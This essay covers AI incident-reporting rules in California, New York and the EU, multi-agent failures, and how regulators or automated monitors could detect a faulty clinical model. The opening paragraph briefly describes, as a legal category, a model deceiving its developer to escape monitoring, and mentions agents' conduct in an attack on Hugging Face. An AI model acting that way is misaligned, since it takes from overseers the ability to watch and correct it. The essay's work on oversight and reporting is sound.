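Two American states have passed laws requiring companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under California's narrow definition, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California law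 would probably have required a report only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. Members of the public can also report incidents in California, but an outsider such as Hugging Face may not know at first which company's model is responsible.

In Europe, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty is separate from the one for high-risk systems, and the July amendment did not delay it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, and the law firm Reed Smith says formal enforcement of the rules for these models starts on 2 August 2026.

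Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance for high-risk systems assumes one faulty system and one event. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. A similar problem could occur in a hospital if one model ranked a patient as non-urgent and a second, which checked scans in order of urgency, reached his scan too late. Each model may have performed within its stated accuracy, and each provider could say that its own product had not failed.

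### Can reports catch what users cannot?

The Commission expects incident reports to reveal risks early, make providers accountable and allow quick action. The best argument for them is that a regulator or provider can combine cases that look unremarkable to the people involved. When a patient dies, the family knows about one death, and the hospital may not see a similar one for two years.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the clot model, and each has one death after a missed clot every two years. Together they have 100 a year, or 8.3 a month. A software update then doubles the rate. The expected rise reaches the limit set by the three-standard-deviation rule, used earlier for alerts and complaints, after 9 ÷ λ months, where λ is the usual number of reported deaths a month.

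| Who looks at the deaths | Usual reported deaths a month | Time until the rise stands out |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital that recognises every case | 0.04 | 18 years |
| A regulator that receives one report in ten | 0.83 | 11 months |
| A regulator that receives every report | 8.3 | 5 weeks |

No hospital could find this fault by counting its own patients' deaths, however careful its staff. A regulator could, and even a poor reporting system would reveal the fault many years sooner than no system. But the table shows that poor reporting would delay detection from the fifth week to the eleventh month, and in that time the faulty update would cause about 80 extra deaths if hospitals kept using it.

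The objection to reporting duties is that they begin only once someone recognises an AI failure, and people may recognise far fewer than one in ten. A missed clot produces no alarm and no odd text on a screen. The patient was already ill, so he may seem to have died of his disease. In the invented case, a radiologist happened to reopen the scan and then check the log. If she had looked only at the written report, she might have blamed the doctor who signed it. A shorter deadline would not have helped then, because it runs from when someone becomes aware of the incident.

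The company that must report a failure also has the most to lose from reporting it. Cruise was required to report its crash to the federal regulator, but its first report omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Such omissions are easier to catch when someone else also reports, which is a reason to require reports from hospitals as well as manufacturers.

Automatic monitoring could supply warnings before anyone connects a death to a model. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that decides whether to approve a retrained model and separately raises an alarm if the version already in use looks unsafe. In one run it approved a new sepsis model while raising an alarm about the old one, since problems with a model in use are a reason to replace it sooner.

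They also tested whether the measure of drift could tell patients at one hospital from patients at another. With groups of at least 500 patients, it detected every switch between hospitals, and at the lower of its two alarm levels it gave no false alarms when the patients came from the same hospital. This is encouraging, but all the groups came from the same two hospitals. The measure also detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss concept drift, such as a new disease that changes what a fever indicates.

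Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither European nor American rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback. A regulator could ask each provider to set a limit in advance and report when its model crosses that limit, even if no patient has died. This would produce more false alarms, and the regulator would need enough staff to read them.
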